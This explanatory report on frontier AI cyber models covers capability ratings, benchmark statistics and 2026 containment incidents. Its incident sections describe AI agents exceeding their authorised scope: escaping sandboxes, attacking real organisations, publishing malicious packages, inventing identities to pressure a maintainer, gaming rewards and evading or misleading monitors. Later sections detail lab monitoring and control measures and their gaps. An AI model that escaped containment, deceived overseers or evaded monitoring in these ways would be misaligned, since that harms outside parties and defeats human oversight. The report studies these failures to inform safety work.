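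### Why one Cyber model was High and the next Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High in August 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the two models scored 32.1% and 48.5% respectively on ExploitGym. OpenAI has published no ExploitGym cut-off for Critical. ExploitGym also supplies the flaws, so no score on it could show that a model meets the zero-day condition.

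The difference in rating probably comes mostly from the models they were built on. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, which OpenAI had already designated as Critical and which scored 42.4% on the same test, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report citing The Verge. Extra security training was unlikely to make Astra less capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only High. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6-Cyber's gains on some specialised tasks were too small to change the rating, and it did worse than Sol on ExploitBench with the usual 300 rounds.

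The High rating is harder to reconcile with what GPT-5.6-Cyber did outside the benchmarks. Besides the V8 and kernel flaws, OpenAI's researchers used it to find a chain of flaws that gave an untrusted app greater control of a popular mobile operating system, and a way to run code remotely on a popular database. The flaws were previously unknown and affected several important systems, some of them surely hardened. The best argument for keeping the model below Critical is that people were working with it. But OpenAI did not describe in its August announcement how much they guided the model, so outsiders can't judge how close it came to Critical.

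GPT-6 Cyber has a stronger record. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux kernel flaws it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 in the same testing system. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, also tested GPT-6 Cyber on a mock power plant and told it almost nothing about the set-up. The model found two zero-days in engineering software for protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong. The mock plant is closer than a browser to the industrial systems OpenAI had in mind when it defined Critical, but it may have had weaker defences than a real plant.

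ExploitGym scores from different months can't be compared directly, even though the test has the same name. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. That is higher than the 32.1% later published for GPT-5.6-Cyber, yet OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on the test. The likely explanation is that OpenAI had switched to a new, more isolated version of the test in the meantime.

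A model's score depends heavily on the test set-up. GPT-5.5, a general model, solved 13% of the tasks for Wang and colleagues and 26% in the June figures. When OpenAI later tested Astra, it used 869 tasks, kept the environment offline and limited how much text a model could produce instead of how long it could run. The comparison of 48.5% with 32.1% is probably fair, since OpenAI published the two scores together, but neither score is comparable with the June results.

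### What ten attempts can establish

No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026. In AISI's original report, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. The table gives the completed runs since then, with the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each result (an approximate 95% confidence interval).

| Model | Completed runs | Compatible success rates |
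|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | 6–51%, or 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

GPT-5.5 has two entries because the published figures conflict. OpenAI's website lists 2 of 10, next to 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) shows that the 2 of 10 was AISI's first figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave 3 of 10, so OpenAI seems to have kept the older number. The same post attributes Mythos Preview's improved result to a newer version of the model but doesn't explain the change in GPT-5.5's. AISI may have rescored a run or repeated the test.

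With only ten runs, the result of a single run can change the conclusion. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally capable, then given the same total number of successes, a gap at least as large as 2 against 7 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. For 3 against 7, the figure is 18%. A reader could reasonably call Sol an improvement based on the older count of 2 but remain unsure based on the newer count of 3.

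The two versions of Mythos Preview are even harder to tell apart. Their ranges overlap from 31% to 60%, and equally capable models would differ by at least three runs about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly forty runs of each version to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence. The newer version's results on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, are better evidence that it had improved. It completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

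Ten runs are enough to show the larger trend. If Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally capable, a gap as wide as 0 successes against 7 would occur less than 1% of the time. Ten runs can also be enough to show that a model can do a task, since one genuine success proves it. It is much harder to show that a model can't, because a model that fails all ten runs might still succeed more than a quarter of the time, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

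### When a score stops meaning much

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so its scores no longer distinguish them. This happened with a set of shorter hacking tasks that AISI uses to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Then Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 missed only one. AISI now has to limit how much text the models can process on each task, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a length. OpenAI has dropped two of the tests it used for the High threshold, including its capture-the-flag contest, because they were saturated.

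Newer tests again leave some room for models to score higher, but their scores can't be compared directly with older ones. With these tests, developers also rely more on expert-led assessments to decide whether a model has crossed the line. Those assessments are closer to the Critical definition but hard for anyone else to repeat.

A score can also depend on what the testers count as success. METR (2026), a research non-profit, measured the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, though the higher figure is far beyond what METR can reliably measure with its tasks. This test covered general software work, but the problem is worse in hacking tests because finding an unintended way in is part of the skill.

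Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to The Insider, OpenAI has a similar worry about its own models and tries to make its tests more realistic.

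Evaluation awareness undermines some findings more than others. A model that detects signs of a test might behave better than usual if the test measures conduct, or deliberately underperform if it measures skill. But detecting a test can't give a model an ability it lacks, so Astra's working browser exploit is good evidence whether or not Astra detected the test.

A model can also score low for more ordinary reasons, such as giving up early or refusing tasks. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and gave up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. On another of OpenAI's tests, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra completed none because it refused them all, so its score badly understates its skill.

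### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked only part of the evidence for the Critical ratings. AISI built and ran The Last Ones itself, and The Decoder reported that AISI's July results also put GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Mythos 5. Irregular ran its own tests of Astra, but OpenAI published the results. University researchers designed ExploitGym, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees co-wrote the paper, and Anthropic helped produce Mythos Preview's score.

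OpenAI measured Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, its results on the 20 recent flaws and both Cyber models' ExploitGym scores. Anthropic measured the CVE Rediscovery results. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, but their tests don't confirm Anthropic's 89.6% figure.

Software maintainers can independently check some of a developer's claims. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave a high severity rating to 81 previously unknown flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber, so the evidence for those discoveries doesn't come from OpenAI alone. Maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real and how serious it is, but they can't confirm that the model found it without human help, which is what distinguishes a Critical model from a very good research tool.

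### From a benchmark to a defended network

Wang and colleagues measured part of the gap between a benchmark and real software by switching the standard defences back on for the ExploitGym tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Even so, 45 working exploits from a single model is a lot. ExploitBench leaves V8's defences on, but it tests the engine outside the full browser that an attacker would have to escape.

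The Last Ones is less like a real company's network. It gives the model its foothold, has no defenders, and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. On a real hospital network, an intruder might lose its access after forty failed attempts, before it reached the patient records. AISI said the results showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The harder network that the two Astra models later broke into also had no human defenders.

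Tests can also understate what a real attacker could do with a model. The developers and AISI limit the time or computing power a model can use, and several results were still improving when models reached the limit. Mythos Preview solved more ExploitGym tasks when the researchers extended the limit from two hours to six, and AISI expects models to get further into its networks with higher limits. A patient attacker with money could also run several models, since different models solve different tasks. Across all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, including the longer runs, models solved 239 tasks, 82 more than the best model solved in two hours.

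## Why is testing these models a risk in itself?

To find out the most a model can do, testers have to remove its restrictions. They learn little about its skill if it refuses its tasks, as Astra did on RemoteExploitBench. Developers and outside testers therefore switch off the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public version, give the model something to attack, and let it work for hours or days. So before release, when nobody yet knows what the model can do, there is a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary users will ever get.

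The testers then depend on containment, which limits the model to the machines they have set up for it. In 2026 containment failed at several organisations, and testers at another had deliberately left the model connected to the internet.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed limited internal datasets and service credentials (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The attack lasted more than four days and also compromised accounts on four other online services (Thubron, *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*). OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the attack.

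OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The testing company Irregular had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

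- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

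The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. The model's task had become impossible and it had tried eight times to stop, but a fault in the test software kept it going. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

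Britain's AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it conceded that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI has since decided to run such tests offline, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

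Kumari reports that Meta also had a case in July, when its Muse Spark 1.1 model altered the database of a real website after a contractor's error gave the model internet access.

These incidents are hard to turn into a rate. Six runs in 141,006 is a small share, but it doesn't measure how often a model attacks a real target that it can reach, because Anthropic picked transcripts in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. AISI's numbers are more useful. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), and AISI's totals imply that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap that wide would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

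That calculation assumes independent runs, but one agent had left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also cautions that AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions.

### Measuring whether a model stays within scope

After the incidents, both companies published tests of whether a model would go beyond its authorised scope when given the opportunity. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible, and added honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract intruders. A model failed if it targeted the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. OpenAI ran the tests in a simulated environment and set its safeguards to record the model's actions without blocking them.

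Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most had no solution inside the sandbox, so a model that stayed within it would have to give up. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Test | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypots, September version | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | Astra: none |
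| OpenAI's honeypots, later version | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 5.51% | GPT-6 Cyber: 0.07% |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 21% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

All three rows show a large improvement, but only figures within the same row are comparable. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the drop from 56% to 5.51% could come from its extra training or from changes to the test. The gap between 0.07% and 3.1% also doesn't show that OpenAI's models are better behaved than Anthropic's, because the two companies tempted their models in different ways and counted different things.

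Even within one company, results depend heavily on how the test is designed. In September, Anthropic tested its models on simulated coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary. But in the weakened sandbox, it went outside in about one scenario in five.

Astra's clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tests, and if there were 100, a model with a true failure rate of 3% would still pass them all about 5% of the time. AISI also got a very different result. Kumari notes that AISI saw models other than Mythos 5 carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software the target depended on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release Astra completed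 such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

That reverses the order in OpenAI's honeypot test. Skill may explain part of the reversal, since AISI counted completed attacks and Astra is better at hacking. Even so, the honeypot results don't show that Astra reliably stays within its scope.

Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In these incidents, Mythos 5 behaved worst while describing its surroundings as simulated, so this suspicion could raise or lower a model's score.

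### Faulty tests or reckless models?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing company website would not necessarily have raised suspicion. A human contractor with the same instructions might well have attacked the wrong company, at least at first.

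AISI's exercise had similar faults. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt implied that the task had no solution within its scope. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

This reading fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because OpenAI's agents got past the isolation instead of happening upon an opening. It doesn't fully explain AISI's case either. AISI found that in some runs the agent left its scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

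By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

There is fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system but rarely did so in the middle of an attack. When Anthropic gave fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified the systems as real in only 1% of its steps.

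Anthropic and AISI both concluded that the models were still trying to complete the exercise they had been given, so none of this means that the models had aims of their own. That is only partly reassuring, because the models attacked the outsiders anyway.

### What the replays add

An incident happens once, with one model in one situation, so no one can tell from the incident alone whether the model or the situation was responsible. To investigate this, Anthropic ran replays, in which it restarted a model from a chosen point in the saved transcript, sometimes after changing a detail, and checked whether the model still took the harmful action.

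In unaltered replays, Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on that system saying that access was forbidden cut this to about 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Extra evidence that the company was real had no effect, because the model already treated the company as real and its own access as permitted. Better instructions would probably have prevented most of the damage.

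Mythos 5 was less responsive. In replays, Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped that plan every time, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

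Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns since. In July, Anthropic had suggested that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may still be true of a model that has not yet begun to go outside its scope, but an instruction given hours earlier is a poor safeguard once it has.

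In their joint review of 23 October, AISI and Anthropic found the same pattern in the attack on the open-source project. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and in 13% when Anthropic first edited the model's notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit proof that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this momentum, meaning that the model's own progress notes lead it to treat the plan as already approved.

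According to Punto Informatico, AISI found in its part of the review that telling the model its target was a real outsider did not lower the rate of attack. This seems to conflict with the fall from 83% to 13%, but a warning placed in the model's own notes before the attack may work better than information from someone else.

The clearest evidence of a model's disposition comes from putting different models in the same situation. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the same attack 83% of the time, while three other models, replayed under similar conditions, did so between 0% and 13% of the time. A faulty test can't explain that difference between the models.

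Anthropic has found one likely contributor. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, so the company released that one. Anthropic now calls that choice a mistake, though it has not identified a single root cause.

The replays also weakened a finding from July that had given Anthropic some comfort. Its research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped without being told to. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint may have been luck. Giving the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty helped much more. It used the command within four turns in every replay that began when its original target disappeared.

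A replay rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack somebody in an ordinary test, because Anthropic mostly chose starting points shortly before the harm. A model may partly have been continuing a course already set in the transcript. Other AI models also graded most of the results. To avoid the problem with starting points, Anthropic also ran a simulated version of the exercise from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. But an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and in every harmful run the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake.

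On the simulated coding tasks, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 in its commentary as the model most likely to try.

Both readings are partly right. Errors and choices in the test set-up put real targets within reach in Anthropic's and AISI's cases, and they explain much of what Opus 4.7 did. They don't explain why Mythos 5 persisted where other models mostly held back. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards to catch such behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the package incident, but about half when Anthropic hid the reasoning from it.

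Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the classifiers on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But vetted security teams may well ask the model to attack something, and they work with some of those safeguards relaxed.

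## What is restricted during training and internal testing?

Because the July incidents happened during testing, OpenAI and Anthropic changed what a model can reach while they train and test it, and paused some of that work until the changes were ready. OpenAI described its measures in four posts between 7 August and 3 September 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 31 August.

### OpenAI's barriers around the model

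Suppose a researcher at OpenAI gives Astra a copy of Ferry, the hospital image server, and asks it to look for flaws. Astra writes a script that creates malformed files and sends them to the server. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code, to limit the damage if a script has unexpected effects. The requirement also covers software that the model's output could compromise. For example, a program that opens Astra's files to grade the test might be missing the same length check as Ferry, so OpenAI has to isolate it too.

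If Astra escaped from the sandbox, network controls should still keep it off the internet. OpenAI says it designed them so that one compromised job or service is not enough to open a route to the internet or the company's other networks. It also restricts the model's tools, since a task that only involves reading Ferry's code doesn't require a web browser.

Agents can also spread through services that many jobs share. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down its training container service, which gives each job its own closed-off space, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI has since removed some shared services and reduced accounts' standing privileges (permanent access rights). An agent that steals a password can do less with it if the account has few such rights.

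OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of Astra and similar models to protect them from theft. Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during training. A thief with a readable checkpoint could run the model on his own machines, without OpenAI's classifiers or monitors, and could try to train away its refusals. An encrypted checkpoint is useless without the key. Encryption does not protect against an employee who holds the key, or against an agent that misbehaves while running normally.

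OpenAI applies the strictest version of these controls to Astra, its specialised cyber models and all other cyber-related work. As of 18 August, it had only started implementing the new requirements, and many Astra jobs were on hold until staff could move them to a compliant environment.

### Monitoring in stages

Before August, OpenAI monitored its staff's use of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement learning runs, where it thought the risk was highest. It did not monitor every job in which a model used tools. ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the runs that led to the Hugging Face attack may not have been monitored.

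The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI went further for Astra and required monitoring whenever the model uses tools, for any purpose. A model without tools can only produce text, so it has far fewer ways to do harm by itself.

Monitoring starts with activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When a classifier flags something suspicious, automated investigators using progressively more computing power examine the model's commands, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The full sequence matters because single steps often look innocent. For example, an agent may log in to a server with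 a valid password that it took from somebody's files two hours earlier.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

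Even so, if both steps took their full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the classifiers first detected trouble, and longer if they didn't detect it immediately. That is short compared with the Hugging Face attack, which lasted more than four days, but an agent might copy a file of passwords in seconds. Both figures are targets, and when OpenAI announced them, it didn't say how often its staff met them. In September OpenAI said that its monitoring of customers' use of Astra resembled its internal monitoring and could stop suspicious activity automatically, so staff may no longer have to make every decision to pause.

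OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights.) So for every 100 hours of chip time that Astra spends on Ferry, monitoring takes about another 20. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers, and that it did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. Outsiders therefore can't work out the overall overhead. It would be 10% of OpenAI's total compute if the company monitored half of that total, but only 1% if it monitored a twentieth.

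The system relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* notes that monitoring is becoming harder as it becomes more important.

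A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to hide anything, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. The activation classifiers and the record of commands should help, because they don't depend on the model's account of what it is doing.

### The pauses from July to October

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times, and some of the pauses overlapped.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
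|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one |
| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training resumed on a smaller scale under stricter controls |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Jobs resumed as staff moved them to compliant environments |
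| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Both resumed, with internet access blocked |

None of the summer pauses stopped all work. OpenAI stressed that some research continued during its two-week pause, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations went on while the largest runs stayed on hold. OpenAI wanted the smaller runs to show how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked before it attempted the large one. This order is reasonable, although a small run may not reveal what a model will learn in a much larger one.

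Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That description fits the 7 August pause, which followed Astra's test results. The two-week pause was instead a response to an attack that had already happened and did not involve Astra.

The September pause followed another containment failure that month, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This happened less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under the new requirements. OpenAI says it contained the incident. It is unclear whether the model's environment already met those requirements. If it did, one error was enough to open a route to the internet, which the network controls were supposed to prevent.

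While training was paused, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents that used misconfigurations and previously unknown flaws to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This offers some reassurance about the monitors, but it doesn't rule out a route that a capable agent could exploit with effort.

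This exercise is the best evidence that the September pause was worthwhile. The weaknesses remained about two months after OpenAI began hardening its research environments, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. The exercise also helped outsiders, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI reported the flaw.

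Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of reporting by Axios, reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic say some unreleased models are more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. The options under discussion include keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. By late November, neither company had imposed a general halt or announced such a decision for its next generation of models.

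### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

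The model's conduct stopped its release, and vetting customers would not have improved that conduct. Neither account cites the model's hacking ability as the reason. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical and was on sale, so another Critical model would not have been a new kind of product.

The decision did not delay OpenAI much. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. Still, OpenAI held back a finished improvement while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers, which is a more convincing sign of restraint than a pause in work that no customer would have noticed.

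If a company shelves a model's release, the model remains on the company's computers. Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risk.

### Anthropic's measures

In Anthropic's July cases, the models reached the internet through a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. While it added more layers, it paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own.

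One of these is a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking is much faster than sending an alert that staff have half an hour to assess. But the classifier covers less than OpenAI's investigators, which also look for data theft and destructive behaviour, and it can only block attempts it detects in time.

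Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and settings in which a model earns rewards, for several weeks. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for these environments because a model that lost reward whenever the classifier caught it could learn to avoid being caught rather than to stay within its limits. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an updated classifier.

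Sandboxes and classifiers don't address why a model would try to escape. Anthropic suspects that part of the reason is faulty training tasks, which a model can cheat at or can't solve honestly. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. One sign was the notes it wrote to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

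To test the suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment shows that such training can cause this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the July incidents. Anthropic had concentrated bad environments that normally make up a small part of the training mix.

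Anthropic's checks also failed because of human error. Its monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the environments in use. The teams that OpenAI pages could make the same mistake, especially late at night after a run of false alarms.

Anthropic now requires outside testers to accept conditions before it gives them an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test must run without internet access, and the tester must check this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. Anthropic wants the limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a model may discover that a claim is false and start to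 doubt what else is real. Anthropic could allow internet access for a particular evaluation if it and the tester can reliably stop a model that goes out of scope.

On 7 August, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its testing partners. Meta has reason to want something similar, since its own incident in July followed a contractor's error.

Anthropic began some of its security work before the July incidents. From April, it reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This work did not cover evaluations run by outsiders, where the incidents happened. In November, Anthropic told Axios that it had also delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security. Pre-training is the early phase in which a model learns from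 large amounts of text.

### Which employees can use a new model?

Staff use carries its own risks, because an employee's coding agent may be able to read the company's source code and change its systems, and an employee could misuse a model whose safeguards are off. Astra and similar models must pass what OpenAI calls a blocking alignment evaluation before staff can use them. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

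OpenAI also says it restored staff access to a model built for long tasks, with more supervision. A monitor follows the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. According to OpenAI, the monitor can pause the session and alert the employee, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This check is weaker than the one on training runs because the employee deciding whether to continue may be the person who most wants the task finished.

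In its four posts on Astra, OpenAI did not say how many employees could use the model before release, or which of them could run it without its cyber safeguards. An outsider would need to know both to judge the risk from a dishonest or careless employee.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the aim of preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself". In an August post, the company said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Controls against accidents may not stop someone who deliberately tries to get around them. The post did not mention how many staff have access to a new model or any review the model must pass before staff use it, though Anthropic may have such a review.

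### What the controls cost, and what outsiders can check

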